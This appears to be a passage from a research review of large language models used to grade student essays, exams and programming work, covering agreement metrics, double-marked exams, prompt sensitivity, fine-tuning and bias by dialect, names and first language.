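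Karim, Wang and Yuan give two reasons for the low QWK. The first is that the Cambridge marks originally ran from 1 to 40, so QWK penalises a one-band error by its distance on that longer scale. This is wrong if they calculated QWK on the three bands, as their set-up implies, because the formula then uses only the distance between bands. The second is that they had far fewer Cambridge essays to train on (1,742, against 8,470 for TOEFL). That is a plausible reason why the model might grade poorly, but it doesn't make the low score an artefact.

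The study's uncertainty estimates also suggest a weak grader. They come from conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible bands that should include the right one about 90% of the time. For Qwen on the Cambridge essays, the sets included the right band 95% of the time but contained 2.3 of the three bands on average. In the invented example, even answering "medium or high" for every essay would be right 96% of the time.

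### What a league table needs

A school would want to know how much better a model grades than a method that ignores the work, and a league table with one number per model doesn't show this. Three additions would make the table usable.

A report of pooled results should also give results for each question. An average of ten questions would hide the result for Hardy's seventh, and the eight ASAP-AES tasks should never be combined into a single QWK. The report should also give the number of answers per question and the number of questions behind each claim. *ALICE* holds back 22 questions to test models on unfamiliar material, but only two are in physics, so a model's score on new physics questions could depend on one of them. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) also estimates how hard each answer is to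 grade.

It also needs label counts for each question. Without them, readers have to guess the constant grader's result by the method applied above to the German contest, which works only with two levels and two suitable metrics.

The third addition is a row for a constant grader, which gives every answer to a question the same score, evaluated with the same metrics on the same test answers. That score should be chosen separately for each question from the training data. On any single question the constant grader's QWK is 0, so the row is most informative for accuracy, F1 or RMSE. When QWK is pooled across questions, the row is essential because it would show whether a QWK of 0.95 comes from reading the essays or from knowing each question's scale.

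## Double-marked exams: LLM error set against disagreement between human markers

An LLM should at least outperform a grader that gives every script the same mark. A harder test compares the LLM's error with the disagreement between two teachers. Measuring that disagreement requires two people to mark every script without seeing each other's marks, which doubles the cost of marking.

*Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) uses marks of this kind from two exams at one university. The first was a computer vision exam worth 35 marks, in which 570 students wrote programs that recognise images. Twenty graders marked it in ten fixed pairs. The second was a machine learning exam worth about 65 marks, which 1,038 students took and 49 graders marked in changing pairs.

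The researchers, mostly at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia, tested 171 configurations on the first exam and 162 on the second. A configuration is a model with a particular prompt and settings. For one question at a time, each model received the question, the rubric, a reference solution, a list of the items that earn marks and the student's code. Nobody ran the code, so the models did not see its output.

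On the first exam, the two graders' totals differed by 2.61 marks on average. The best configuration, Google's Gemini 3 Flash with a neutral prompt, differed from the average of the two graders by 1.64 marks, and five other configurations also stayed below 2.61. These lower figures may not mean that the LLMs mark better than people, because the LLMs were compared with an average of two graders, which is easier for any marker to match than a single grader's mark.

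### Why an average is easier to match

Suppose every script has a true mark, and each marker gives that mark plus an error. The errors average zero, have the same variance v for every marker, and are unrelated from one marker to the next. Averaging two marks halves the variance of the error, so the variances of the differences are:

two markers against each other = v + v = 2v

a third marker against the average of the first two = v + v/2 = 1.5v

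a perfect grader against that average = 0 + v/2 = 0.5v

The typical size of a difference is the square root of its variance. A third marker would therefore differ from the average by √(1.5/2) = √0.75, or 0.87, of the distance between two markers. That is 13% less, although the third marker is no better than the others. Even a perfect grader would miss the average by half the distance between two markers. (These ratios are exact for RMSE and roughly right for MAE if the errors are bell-shaped.)

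| Average difference in marks | Computer vision exam (35 marks) | Machine learning exam (about 65 marks) |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect grader against the average (estimate) | 1.31 | 2.57 |
| LLM against the average | 1.64 (Gemini 3 Flash) | 3.40 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Third human against the average (estimate) | 2.26 | 4.44 |
| Two humans against each other | 2.61 | 5.13 |

Habibullah and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark, the disagreement between human markers, favours the AI, which matters for the weaker configurations. On the first exam, GPT-5.5 with a neutral prompt was off by 2.43 marks, less than the 2.61 between the human markers but more than the 2.26 expected of a third human. On the second exam, the best open model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, was off by 4.47, comfortably below the 5.13 between the human markers but level with a third human.

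The two Gemini models beat both benchmarks. The same formulas give a rough estimate of Gemini 3 Flash's error. Its squared difference from the average human mark is (1.64/2.61)² × 2v = 0.79v. The human marks account for 0.5v of that, which leaves 0.29v for the model. Since √0.29 ≈ 0.54, its typical error would be about half that of a human marker.

The average gap between paired human markers ranged from 0.85 marks in the most consistent pair to 3.55 in the least consistent, so an LLM that beats the average pair may still be less consistent than the best one.

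### The third-grader test

To avoid the uneven comparison, Habibullah and colleagues treat the LLM as a third grader and compare it with each person separately. For each student they calculate

d = (|LLM − first grader| + |LLM − second grader|) / 2 − |first grader − second grader|

If the two graders gave 24 and 28, their marks differ by 4. An LLM mark of 26 is 2 away from each, so d = 2 − 4 = −2. An LLM mark of 31 is 7 and 3 away, an average of 5, so d = 5 − 4 = +1. The researchers then average d over all students. If the 95% interval around that average lies below zero, the LLM's marks differ from the graders' marks less than the graders' marks differ from each other. If the interval includes zero, the LLM is on a par with a human grader.

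| Configuration, computer vision exam | MAE against the average | Average d (95% interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, neutral prompt | 1.64 | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.36) | better than a human grader |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, lenient prompt | 1.79 | −0.37 (−0.56 to −0.18) | better |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, neutral prompt | 1.86 | −0.37 (−0.55 to −0.18) | better |
| GPT-5.5, lenient prompt | 2.25 | −0.01 (−0.22 to +0.21) | on a par |
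| GPT-5.5, neutral prompt | 2.43 | +0.19 (−0.02 to +0.41) | on a par |
| Gemini Flash-Lite, neutral prompt | 3.34 | +1.03 | worse |
| Claude Opus 5, neutral prompt | 3.54 | +1.13 | worse |

The 13% correction fits this table well. It predicts that a third human would be 2.26 marks from the average, and the configuration at 2.25 has an average d of almost exactly zero. Of the six configurations below 2.61, three are better than a human grader and three are about as good, including Flash-Lite when it could reason before answering. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 ran with their reasoning switched off, so they might do better in normal use.

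The test gives the same d to any LLM mark between the two graders' marks, whether it is next to one of them or exactly in the middle. When the graders agree, the LLM can at best match them, so it can only do better than them on scripts where they disagree.

The test also uses totals, which look better than the marks for individual questions because errors on different questions partly cancel. Flash-Lite's totals had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the graders' average, compared with 0.65 for its marks on the second question. The correlation for individual questions matters more to a student who wants to know which answer went wrong.

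### Swapping one marker for an LLM

Some exams have more than two markers per answer, which allows a more direct check: replacing one marker with an LLM and seeing whether agreement changes. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) did this with 631 German answers by students of economics, medicine and related subjects. Between two and five trained raters had judged each answer, mostly on yes/no criteria such as whether it named the most likely diagnosis. When an LLM using the best model and prompt replaced one rater, the group's agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, stayed level or rose on 91 of 103 criteria.

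The study also used the alternative annotator test, which leaves out each human in turn and checks whether the LLM matches the remaining raters at least as well as that person did. The LLMs passed on 90 criteria. All the models were open-weight and ran locally, so no student's answer had to go to an outside company.

These results are encouraging but probably slightly overstate how well the LLMs grade. Each task had about 50 or more configurations and between 48 and 122 answers, so the best configuration probably did well partly by luck. Agreement can also rise because the LLM replaced a weak rater. Baumartz and colleagues note that one rater's marks often had a different distribution from the others'.

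### Removing the noise from the reference score

Marking everything twice is expensive, and most studies can't run a third-grader test. Proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE) needs second marks only for a sample of scripts. Researchers use the sample to estimate the noise in the human marks and then subtract it:

PRMSE = 1 − (MSE against the reference − noise) / (variance of the reference − noise)

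The noise in the reference is half the average squared difference between two markers if the reference is one person's mark, and a quarter of the average squared difference if it is the average of two marks. The measure is 0 for a grader that gives everyone the average mark and 1 for a perfect grader.

Suppose two markers' marks have an average squared difference of 8. The noise variance is then 4 in a single mark and 2 in an average of two. An LLM has an MSE of 6 against the averages, whose variance is 18. Subtracting the noise from both figures gives a PRMSE of 1 − 4/16 = 0.75. Against one marker's marks, the same LLM has an MSE of 8 and the variance is 20, so the corrected PRMSE is still 0.75. Without the correction, the two results would be 0.67 and 0.60, and the LLM would seem less accurate against one marker only because single marks are noisier. A single human marker in this example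 also has a PRMSE of 0.75, so the LLM is as accurate as one human marker.

Like QWK, PRMSE has the weakness of rising when students differ more from each other. It also needs a good estimate of the noise, which a handful of double-marked scripts can't provide. Baumartz and colleagues mention cross-replication reliability, a relative of kappa that serves a similar purpose when the marks are categories.

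### A strict prompt that broke 14 of 17 open models

The results so far come from neutral or lenient prompts. The neutral prompt in the KAUST study described the model as a "strict but fair" teaching assistant. The researchers also tried a harsher version with three sentences, any of which a busy instructor could easily write. The first called the model a harsh teaching assistant, the second told it to give the minimum defensible score for incomplete or faulty work, and the third was "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly."

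With this prompt, 14 of the 17 open-weight models were off by more than 8 marks out of 35 on average on the first exam. The marks of 114 students in the test set had a standard deviation of 8.0, so giving every student the average mark would be off by at most 8.0 marks on average. These 14 models therefore probably did worse than a grader that ignored the students' work. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B gave practically every student a zero, and GLM-4-9B gave an average of 0.56 marks.

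Large models got worse too. The MAE of GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters, rose from 5.66 to 21.02, while that of Qwen3-Coder, which has 480 billion, rose only from 3.14 to 3.78. The proprietary models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also got worse, but without collapsing. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 1.86 to 2.75 and GPT-5.5 from 2.43 to 4.43, so both went from below the human graders' MAE of 2.61 to above it.

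Habibullah and colleagues then tested the sentences separately. Mistral Small had an MAE of 3.66 with the neutral prompt and 5.62 with the "harsh" sentence alone. Adding the minimum-score sentence raised it to 10.33. Adding the partial-credit sentence instead raised it to 26.04, with the model giving everyone zero. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the minimum-score sentence did more damage than the partial-credit one. Replacing "harsh" with "fair" barely helped when the other two sentences stayed. Two other stern prompts, which asked for precision but didn't tell the model to withhold credit, each broke only 2 of the 13 models that received them.

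The most likely explanation seems to be that the rule contradicts the rest of the prompt, which lists partial marks for every item. On one script, both graders gave the first question full marks (12 out of 12), while the Qwen model listed items worth 10 marks in its explanation and then entered a score of 0. But if the contradiction were the whole cause, removing the list of partial marks should have helped, and it made all five models in that test worse. The researchers do not identify the cause. The missing output may also matter, because a model that can't see whether a program ran might apply the rule to every student.

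### Why the same prompt helped on the second exam

On the machine learning exam, the strict prompt made ten of the 17 open models worse and seven better. With the neutral prompt, 15 of the 17 were too generous on this exam, so the strict prompt offset some of their leniency. Qwen3-Coder 480B gave 9.52 marks too many on average with the neutral prompt, and the strict prompt reduced that excess. On the first exam, no open model was more than 1.68 marks too generous with the neutral prompt, so there was little leniency to offset.

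The more lenient a model was to begin with, the more the strict prompt helped it (the correlation was −0.73 across 16 models). Likewise, the lenient prompt helped harsher models more. On the first exam, GPT-5.4 was 4.45 marks too harsh, and the lenient prompt cut its MAE from 4.69 to 2.69. On the second exam, the same prompt raised its MAE from 4.30 to 8.30.

A low MAE can therefore come from two errors that happen to cancel on one exam. Reporting the signed error with the neutral prompt would reveal this. Teachers can't rely on a ranking of models from another exam, since the 17 open models' errors on the two exams were uncorrelated (−0.07). Other studies have also found that rewording a prompt has large effects, though few have tested the same wording on a second exam.

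### What fine-tuning repaired

Habibullah and colleagues next used the graders' marks to fine-tune five open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. They trained the models on about 3,900 marked answers from 80% of the students in both exams and tested them on answers from the other 20%. Before fine-tuning, all five models were worse than a human grader on both exams.

| Held-out students | Computer vision exam | Machine learning exam |
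|---|---|---|
| Two humans against each other | 2.83 | 5.19 |
| Third human against the average (estimate) | 2.45 | 4.49 |
| Five models before fine-tuning | 4.06 to 7.99 | 4.66 to 12.30 |
| Five models after fine-tuning | 1.75 to 2.01 | 3.29 to 3.53 |

In the third-grader test, the fine-tuned models beat a human grader in nine of ten combinations of model and exam, and tied in the tenth. Two of the wins on the first exam were narrow. Fine-tuning also made the models much less sensitive to harsh prompts, which now changed the MAE by at most 0.32 marks. Before fine-tuning, a harsh prompt had raised the MAE of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from 4.06 to 23.81 on the first exam.

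Large errors also became rare after fine-tuning. On the first exam, the worst untrained model was off by more than 10 marks for 43 of the 114 held-out students, compared with none or one for each fine-tuned model.

Training only on the first exam reduced the models' average error on the second from 7.95 to 5.36, and training only on the second reduced their error on the first from 5.54 to 3.57. Both results are still worse than a third human marker's. A department would therefore need marks from its own exam. The smaller training set had double-marked scripts from 456 students, which is a lot for most courses.

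The fine-tuned models have another advantage in this test because they learned from the same pool of graders who marked the test scripts, so they could pick up the graders' shared habits along with the rubric. This is useful to an exam board that wants consistent marks, but it makes a win in the third-grader test weaker evidence of good marking.

### National essays in Estonia

Essays leave more room for disagreement than code. In the Estonian trial exams that Karjus and colleagues studied, two assessors marked each of 781 grade 9 essays and 764 grade 12 essays. Totals ran from 0 to 27, the sum of nine categories worth up to 3 marks each. The researchers compared the LLMs' scores with the average of the two assessors' scores.

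| Model | Grade 9: bias | Grade 9: MAE | Grade 9: inside human range | Grade 12: bias | Grade 12: MAE | Grade 12: inside human range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.46 | 2.66 | 67% | – | – | – |
| o4-mini | 0.00 | 2.68 | 68% | – | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 | +1.71 | 2.94 | 64% | +4.68 | 4.97 | 36% |
| Gemini 2 Flash | −1.11 | 2.95 | 61% | +1.73 | 3.35 | 55% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −3.66 | 4.24 | 46% | – | – | – |

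The two human benchmarks in this study are biased in opposite directions. For each category, Karjus and colleagues compare the LLM's error with an assessor's typical distance from the average of the two assessors' scores. That distance is half the gap between the assessors, which by the earlier calculation is the error a perfect grader would have. An LLM that comes near this benchmark, as some did for vocabulary, is therefore doing very well.

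The "human range" is much easier to hit. It runs from the sum of the lower marks in each category to the sum of the higher marks. If two assessors differ by one mark in six categories, and each gives the higher mark in three of them, their totals are identical but the range is six marks wide. Even the best models' scores still fell outside this range for about a third of grade 9 essays and nearly half of grade 12 essays.

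GPT-4.1's bias on the grade 12 essays seems large, although Karjus and colleagues call the biases relatively small. The assessors' average mark was 13.92, and the model's was about a third higher. Its MAE is barely larger than its bias, so it must have overmarked nearly every essay. Warning against leniency in the prompt only reduced the bias to +4.27. Subtracting a fixed number of marks would probably have worked better, but someone would first have had to mark enough essays to know the number.

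The human marks were also imperfect. In the live upper-secondary exam, 51% of 69 appeals in 2023 and 60% of 96 in 2024 led to a higher mark. Students appeal when they expect to gain, so we can't infer much about the average essay from these figures, but they do show that a mark can change even after two assessors have graded the essay.

### When the reference is a single mark

Many studies have only one human mark per script, so they can't separate the LLM's errors from the marker's. In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, Sapkota and Murshed (2026) had six LLMs mark a seven-question discrete mathematics exam taken by 28 students. Each model used a strict prompt and a "liberal" one that gave credit for sound ideas in imperfect notation. The liberal prompt lowered the average error on exam totals for all six models.

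| Gemini 3.1 Pro, exam totals | MAE | RMSE | Correlation with the human totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict prompt | 12.66 | 15.24 | 0.58 |
| Liberal prompt | 8.00 | 10.66 | 0.34 |

The liberal prompt gave the lowest MAE of all twelve combinations, and the strict prompt gave the highest correlation. Correlation doesn't measure harshness, which a teacher could correct by adding marks back, but that wouldn't fix a bad ranking. However, 28 students are too few to say which prompt ranks better. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.26 to 0.78 with the strict prompt and from about −0.04 to 0.63 with the liberal prompt.

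Both results look poor compared with giving every student the class average. Sapkota and Murshed also report RMSE divided by the range of the human totals, which implies a range of about 30 marks. For 28 students, a range that size usually means a standard deviation of 7 or 8. That would also be the RMSE of giving everyone the average, well below the best LLM's 10.66.

### Marks bunched in the middle

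Two British studies of university essays found that LLMs gave weak work too many marks and strong work too few, as Rangel and Davalos found with American school essays. *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (Kay, Rutherford and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant, both since superseded, on 50 first-year bioscience essays. One academic had marked each essay on seven criteria.

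The researchers tested two models in four set-ups. In the first, each model got only the essay and the rubric. In the second, it marked all the essays in one long chat. The other two added human marks to the chat, one with written feedback and one without. The human average was 66.1 out of 100. Seven of the eight combinations of model and set-up gave higher averages, by up to 7.3 marks, and all eight had a narrower spread than the human marks. The long chat without human marks was the most lenient and had the narrowest spread. Adding human marks reduced the leniency, but not reliably.

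For every extra mark the academic gave, the LLM's mark rose by 0.038. An essay that earned 50 from the academic would get about 66 from the LLM, and one that earned 80 would get about 67. On that estimate, the LLMs came close to giving every essay the same mark. Their average mark looked reasonable, but individual essays were up to 24 marks too low or 21 too high.

The larger study, OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, is the Cambridge-led test described earlier. It covers 761 psychology essays that 125 students volunteered. The researchers tried 27 prompts on each of Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, used a fifth of the essays to choose the best, and combined the three models' marks. Some prompts described the usual spread of marks and warned against bunching marks together.

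| University | Essays | Same degree band as the human mark | Average difference (out of 100) | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 |

The spread of the LLMs' marks was 0.47 to 0.82 times that of the human marks. According to the report, agreement at Cambridge was close to what the sector generally expects between two human markers. The essays had only their official, moderated marks, so agreement between human markers could not be measured on the same essays.

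Some of this bunching comes from noise in the human marks. A very high mark partly reflects the essay's quality and partly luck, and a perfect grader would remove the luck. If 70% of the variance in human marks reflects real differences in quality, a perfect grader's marks would have √0.7 = 0.84 of the human spread, and essays that humans marked 15 above the mean would average only 10.5 above it. Claude's 0.82 at Nottingham could therefore be harmless.

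Gemini's spread of 0.47 at Cambridge is harder to explain by noise in the human marks. A perfect grader would have that spread only if just 22% of the variance in the human marks reflected quality. The bioscience slope of 0.038 would require an even more implausible amount of noise. Noise therefore explains some of the bunching in the milder cases, and the rest is a fault in the LLMs.

### Mistakes that markers share

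All the corrections for noise assume that markers' errors are unrelated. If two markers make the same error, it doesn't show up in the difference between their scores. Suppose each marker's independent errors have variance v and their shared errors have variance s. The difference between the markers still has variance 2v, but a perfect marker's difference from their average has variance v/2 + s. For an LLM that makes only the shared errors, that variance is v/2, so the LLM appears more accurate than the perfect marker.

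The double-marked exams can't rule this out. In the KAUST study, the graders and the LLMs used the same rubric, and a valid but unusual program could lose marks from all of them. Habibullah and colleagues note that they didn't measure how often this happens, and they call the winners of their test more reliable, not more correct. Running the programs would give some evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. An exam board that needs a second marker can still use the test to find out whether adding the LLM would increase disagreement.

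LLMs also share mistakes with each other. In the psychology study, every pair of systems had a QWK above 0.74, higher than their agreement with the human marks at any of the three universities. All three systems gave somewhat higher marks to longer essays with a wider vocabulary and more complex sentences, while the human marks were almost unrelated to these features. This fault was visible only because the human markers didn't share it. If they had also rewarded long essays, the LLMs would have agreed with them more often without marking any better.

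## Repeated runs, reworded prompts and altered student work

Most published results come from one model with one prompt, and often a single run. A school will write its own prompt, the developer will probably replace the model within a year, and the next class will write differently. Researchers can test how well a result holds up by repeating the run, or by changing one thing at a time, such as the model or the student's name.

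### Same essay, same prompt, three runs

LLMs usually choose their words partly at random, so the same essay can get different marks from one run to the next. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment*, set it low and had five models mark 67 essays by master's students at an Italian university. Each model gave every essay three separate marks out of 30.

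| Grader | Average bias | RMSE, runs 1 to 3 | Correlation with human marks, runs 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | +2.80 | 3.63, 3.64, 3.63 | 0.05, −0.01, −0.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 | +2.60 | 3.37, 3.48, 3.61 | 0.12, −0.06, −0.14 |
| GPT-4 | +1.38 | 2.64, 2.78, 2.78 | 0.11, −0.02, 0.01 |
| Mistral 24B | −0.71 | 2.38, 2.64, 2.66 | 0.10, −0.06, −0.04 |
| DeepSeek v2 | +0.45 | 2.36, 2.32, 2.50 | 0.11, 0.11, −0.15 |
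| Always the average human mark | 0 | 2.15 | none |

The last row is a new calculation from the spread of the human marks. The models' average errors hardly change between runs, but their marks barely correlate with the human ones, and every model does worse than a grader that ignores the essays. Correcting each model's leniency or harshness wouldn't be enough, since it would still leave an RMSE of 2.3 to 2.5. The human marks may partly explain these results. Half of them fell between 25 and 28, and the university kept no record of which marker gave which score, so nobody can calculate the error between human markers.

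Gaggioli and colleagues describe the models as both highly consistent, which fits the average errors, and inconsistent, which fits the ranking of individual essays. They measured agreement on the ranking with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all three runs put the essays in the same order. The highest W for total marks was 0.42, which corresponds to a rank correlation of only about 0.13 between two runs.

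W is misleading when a grader gives every essay the same score, though. Claude gave every essay 6 out of 6 for pertinence in all three runs, which is perfectly consistent, but its W was 0.00, the worst possible value, because identical scores don't rank the essays.

*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* cites an earlier test of GPT-3 on 12,100 TOEFL essays, in which the model was also more consistent than accurate. Repeated runs agreed with each other at a QWK of 0.682 but with the official levels at 0.388.

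Averaging several runs removes only the part of the error that changes from run to run:

MSE of the average of k runs = lasting error + (run-to-run error) / k

If a grader's MSE is 4, of which 1 comes from run-to-run changes, averaging ten runs lowers the MSE to 3.1. The RMSE falls from 2.00 to 1.76, and more runs cannot lower it below 1.73. Repeated runs may be more useful for choosing which scripts a person should check.

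### Eighteen models, one prompt

Changing the model can affect grades far more than running the same model again. Jukiewicz (2025), in *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment*, gave 18 models the same prompt and 6,081 answers from an introductory programming course. The models could grade each answer as correct (1 point), almost correct (0.5) or incorrect (0). The table shows six of the models. The teachers' counts of 0 and 0.5 are calculated from their published average.

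| Grader | Gave 0 | Gave 0.5 | Gave 1 | Average | ICC with teachers | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | about 1,105 | about 1,122 | 3,854 | 0.726 | – | – |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 1,281 | 2,207 | 2,593 | 0.608 | 0.470 | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 2,451 | 1,051 | 2,579 | 0.511 | 0.438 | 78% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1,404 | 3,096 | 1,581 | 0.515 | 0.365 | 63% |
| GPT-5 | 2,893 | 1,345 | 1,843 | 0.414 | 0.378 | 67% |
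| DeepSeek Reasoner | 3,579 | 798 | 1,704 | 0.346 | 0.295 | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 4,186 | 264 | 1,631 | 0.290 | 0.204 | 49% |

The most lenient model gave twice as many marks as the harshest for the same work, and all 18 were harsher than the teachers. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini have nearly the same average, but the mini version gave half marks three times as often. (Jukiewicz describes the GPT-5 family as mostly giving full marks, which the counts contradict.)

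The intraclass correlation (ICC) is nearly the same as QWK on a sample this large. Harsh grading therefore lowers it, and the ranking partly reflects leniency. The old, small Claude Haiku 3.5 ranked first, ahead of the larger Claude Opus 4.1.

The study doesn't report accuracy, but the number of marks given at each level shows the highest accuracy each model could have reached. GPT-4.1 nano gave full marks to 1,631 answers, so it can have matched at most 1,631 of the teachers' 3,854 full marks. Adding the maximum for the other two levels gives 3,000 matches, or 49% of answers. A grader that gave every answer full marks would match the teachers on 63%. Six of the 18 models couldn't have reached 63% however their marks were distributed among the answers.

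The prompt may explain some of the models' harshness. Teachers had a description of each grade, but the prompt contained only the three labels and didn't define how serious a fault makes an answer "almost correct". Jukiewicz also suggests that tired or lenient teachers may have made mistakes. The models agreed well with their majority verdict, but shared errors could explain this.

A school that changes its model or prompt therefore needs to check severity again. A few strict sentences in the prompt were enough to make most open models useless on the KAUST programming exam. A model can also change while keeping the same name. According to the review in *Investigating first-language bias*, a 2024 study by Pack and colleagues found that the correlation between model and human scores fell between two dates.

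### Finer scales and reworded answers

Deng and colleagues kept the model and the science answers fixed and changed the number of labels. Accuracy fell from 76% with two labels to 57% with five, and kappa fell from 0.51 to 0.34. Some loss of accuracy is inevitable, because merging labels can turn a mismatch into a match but never the reverse. The fall in kappa suggests the model also had trouble with the finer distinctions. The five labels have no order, so the result may not apply to longer scales of ordered marks.

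Deng and colleagues also used software to alter the students' answers. Paraphrasing made almost no difference to accuracy, typos and irrelevant extra words lowered it somewhat, and replacing words with synonyms lowered it most. However, automatic synonym tools often pick a word that doesn't fit. In the two failures that they examined, the swap had changed the meaning or broken the grammar, so a lower mark may have been right. In a test of this kind, a person needs to confirm that the altered answer still deserves the original mark. Deng and colleagues also tried answers written to manipulate the grader, and the model rejected more than 90% of them.

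### Writing style and dialect

The same method can test for bias. Researchers change only a clue about who wrote a piece of work and compare the two marks. They also need to mark the unchanged work again to see how much the marks vary anyway. Hardy compared a single pair of prompts with different race labels and didn't include this check. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025), a study of gender bias in written feedback, did so by resubmitting 300 unaltered essays.

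In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote 20 short essays and rewrote each in three ways, keeping the content the same. Two models marked them out of 10. The prompt included an instruction to ignore grammar, style and non-standard English.

| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B: points lost | Cohen's d | Qwen 2.5 72B: points lost | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
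| Informal language | 1.90 | 4.25 | 1.20 | 2.29 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 2.92 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 1.19 | 0.30 | 0.64 |

Cohen's d usually divides a difference by the spread of marks between students, and 0.8 counts as large. Here it divides by the spread of the differences between paired essays, so the d of 4.25 reflects how uniform the penalty was. Nearly every informal essay lost about two points, which is a better measure of the penalty's size and is large enough to matter. Most maths and programming answers lost little or nothing, perhaps because a correct answer is easy to recognise however the student words it.

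The essays were artificial, and nobody marked the rewritten versions by hand. Slang can blur an argument, so part of the penalty may be fair, but lost clarity seems very unlikely to explain two points out of ten.

Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, got a much better result from a system in which GPT-5-series models look for specific features in an answer and a separate formula turns them into a score. They introduced random spelling errors into 545 real answers, marked from 1 to 5, to questions about skills such as teamwork. With 30% of the characters altered, the average score fell only from 3.11 to 2.98 (d = −0.11). At 40%, where the text is close to unreadable, it fell to 2.24 (d = −0.70). Random typos differ from informal or second-language English, so the two studies don't contradict each other. Scoring specific features may also leave less room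 for a general impression of the writing to affect the score.

Dialect also affected scores on essays but not on maths answers. For *Nonstandard English and the Automated Scoring of Open-Ended Math Problems*, Siedahmed, Kodwani and colleagues collected 394 real maths answers with features of African American Vernacular English, such as "they is", and made copies with those features changed to standard English. GPT-4o's scores didn't depend on the dialect features, although they did depend on the prompt. Most copies still contained other non-standard features or typos, so the experiment tested only small changes. In earlier essay experiments reviewed in the paper, GPT-4 penalised the dialect slightly less than people did, and better prompts reduced the penalty without removing it.

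Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested the effect of dialect outside grading by asking 19 models whether the writers of matched texts sounded educated. The share of "yes" answers was 69 percentage points lower for the African American Vernacular English versions. Grading for "academic tone" involves a similar judgment.

### Names and other clues about the student

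Names have much weaker effects. In Törnberg's study, changing a name moved most answers by a few percentage points, in both directions. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Being listed first helped a candidate as much as any demographic effect they measured.

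A school that swaps names on essays and finds no difference in grades has not ruled out bias. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared names, dialect, earlier conversation and explicit labels as demographic cues, and found that a test using only one of them would get the direction of the group difference wrong in a quarter to a third of cases. Removing names before grading is easy and sensible, but it leaves dialect in the text.

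Feedback can also differ when the mark stays the same. Education Week (2026) reports an experiment in which four models gave feedback on identical essays with different descriptions of the writer. The models more often told writers described as students of color to "polish" their work.

The maths experiment *Dollar General or Whole Foods?* shows how easily such tests can mislead. It gave eight models two pieces of work with the same maths but different signs of family income, such as the shop where a mother bought food. Each model marked both pieces 30 times. Gemini 2.0 Flash marked the poorer-sounding student 10.17 points lower out of 100, and GPT-4 Turbo 2.13 points lower. Five models showed no gap, but several of them gave full marks to both pieces, which deserved 67%. A model that gives every piece the same mark will never show a gap, however inaccurate its marks are.

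The p-values for the two gaps are tiny because each model marked the work many times. But there were only two pieces of work, so the p-values show that Gemini reliably treated these two texts differently, not how it would treat other students' work.

For comparison with human markers, an abstract in the AEA RCT Registry describes an experiment in which 203 teachers marked the same class's assignments with randomly assigned names. The researchers found no significant bias by name, ethnicity or gender, but different teachers gave very different grades to identical work.

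### Errors by group and by score level

Even a large difference between groups can disappear from an overall accuracy figure. In the TOEFL study, Gemma put between 75.6% and 79.8% of essays in the right band for each of 11 first languages, which looks fair. The results for each band look very different:

| First language | All essays | Low band | Medium band | High band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 76.5% of 1,100 | 20.0% of 15 | 63.6% of 412 | 85.6% of 673 |
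| Japanese | 79.1% of 1,100 | 63.9% of 233 | 91.9% of 679 | 51.6% of 188 |

Gemma correctly graded only half of the Japanese speakers' best essays and marked the rest down, while it marked up many of the German speakers' weaker essays. These errors nearly cancel because most German speakers' essays were in the high band and most Japanese speakers' essays were in the medium band. In each of the three bands, essays by speakers of European languages scored 0.21 to 0.33 points higher on the five-point scale than those by speakers of East Asian languages.

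This may reflect differences in essay quality rather than bias, because the bands are wide and a group with many strong writers probably has better essays within each band too. The published figures fit this explanation well, with a rank correlation of 0.96 (calculated for this report) between the 11 languages' average offsets and their shares of high-band essays. However, a model that penalised typical second-language errors could produce the same pattern. Separating the two explanations would require finer human marks or experiments that change only the errors.

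Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) found in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* that GPT-4o's errors on some essay topics were larger for non-native speakers whom it had correctly identified as non-native in a separate session. The model may be reacting to the writer's background, but the essays easiest to identify as non-native may also contain the most language errors. Five of the six topics had between 26 and 60 non-native writers, too few for a precise estimate.

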